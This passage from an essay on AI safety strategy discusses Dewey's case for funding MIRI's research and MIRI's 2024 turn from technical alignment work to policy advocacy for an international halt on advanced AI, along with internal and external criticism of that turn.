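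Dewey nevertheless wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of the research. Few other funders were likely to, so its money would make an unusually large difference. Continuing the programme would also give other researchers a chance to take it up, and give Dewey a chance to discover that he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to do this. He also expected the programme to attract fewer new people to AI safety than other research would, which counted against funding it.

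This is close to the reasoning behind the allocation rule. A low probability of success weakens the case for spending the next dollar, but the small number of people working on the problem strengthens it. Later progress has supported Dewey's view of what advanced AI would look like, since the leading systems use machine learning and developers train them partly on human judgments. That progress doesn't show that the money was wasted, because someone who backs an idea with a 10% chance of success should expect it to fail nine times out of ten. It also doesn't show that Dewey's preferred approach will align transformative AI.

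### MIRI's own switch

MIRI had changed direction several times before it turned to policy. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working on alignment. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) describes the later changes. MIRI began a new research push with more engineering in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. After looking for better plans, MIRI shifted its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, supported by public communication. Alignment research continued, but probably as a lower priority.

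Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gives two main reasons. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think that dangerous AI might need few further breakthroughs. The second is that politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the participants for their P(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as more pessimistic about alignment but relatively more hopeful about governments.

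MIRI's leaders had expected disaster for years. They had mainly changed their minds about which work would do the most good if the pessimists were right. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not accept a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. People who follow the hedged plan also want an off switch, so some of MIRI's new work could be useful even to someone who thinks its forecast is probably wrong.

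The decision had critics inside and outside MIRI. One staff member argued in a footnote to the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. They expected more from technical work that could inform safety standards and persuade developers than from new laws within three years. In the online discussion, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Another welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work well.

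At the end of 2024, MIRI was setting up several new teams and had just over two years of reserves, so it dropped its plan for a formal fundraiser that year (MIRI, 2024). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and MIRI's researchers published the draft agreement for a halt. By December 2026 no government had adopted the agreement. MIRI may have helped make the developers' calls for slower progress respectable, but the systems' growing abilities and the year's security incidents could explain those calls just as well.

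So far the critics' prediction looks at most half right. MIRI has not won a halt, but alignment research has continued. MIRI was a small organisation whose leaders had already lost faith in their main research programme, so its departure probably did little harm to the mainline plan. Even someone with the director's credence of 26% could therefore approve of MIRI's decision and still think the companies' safety teams would be making a mistake if they followed.
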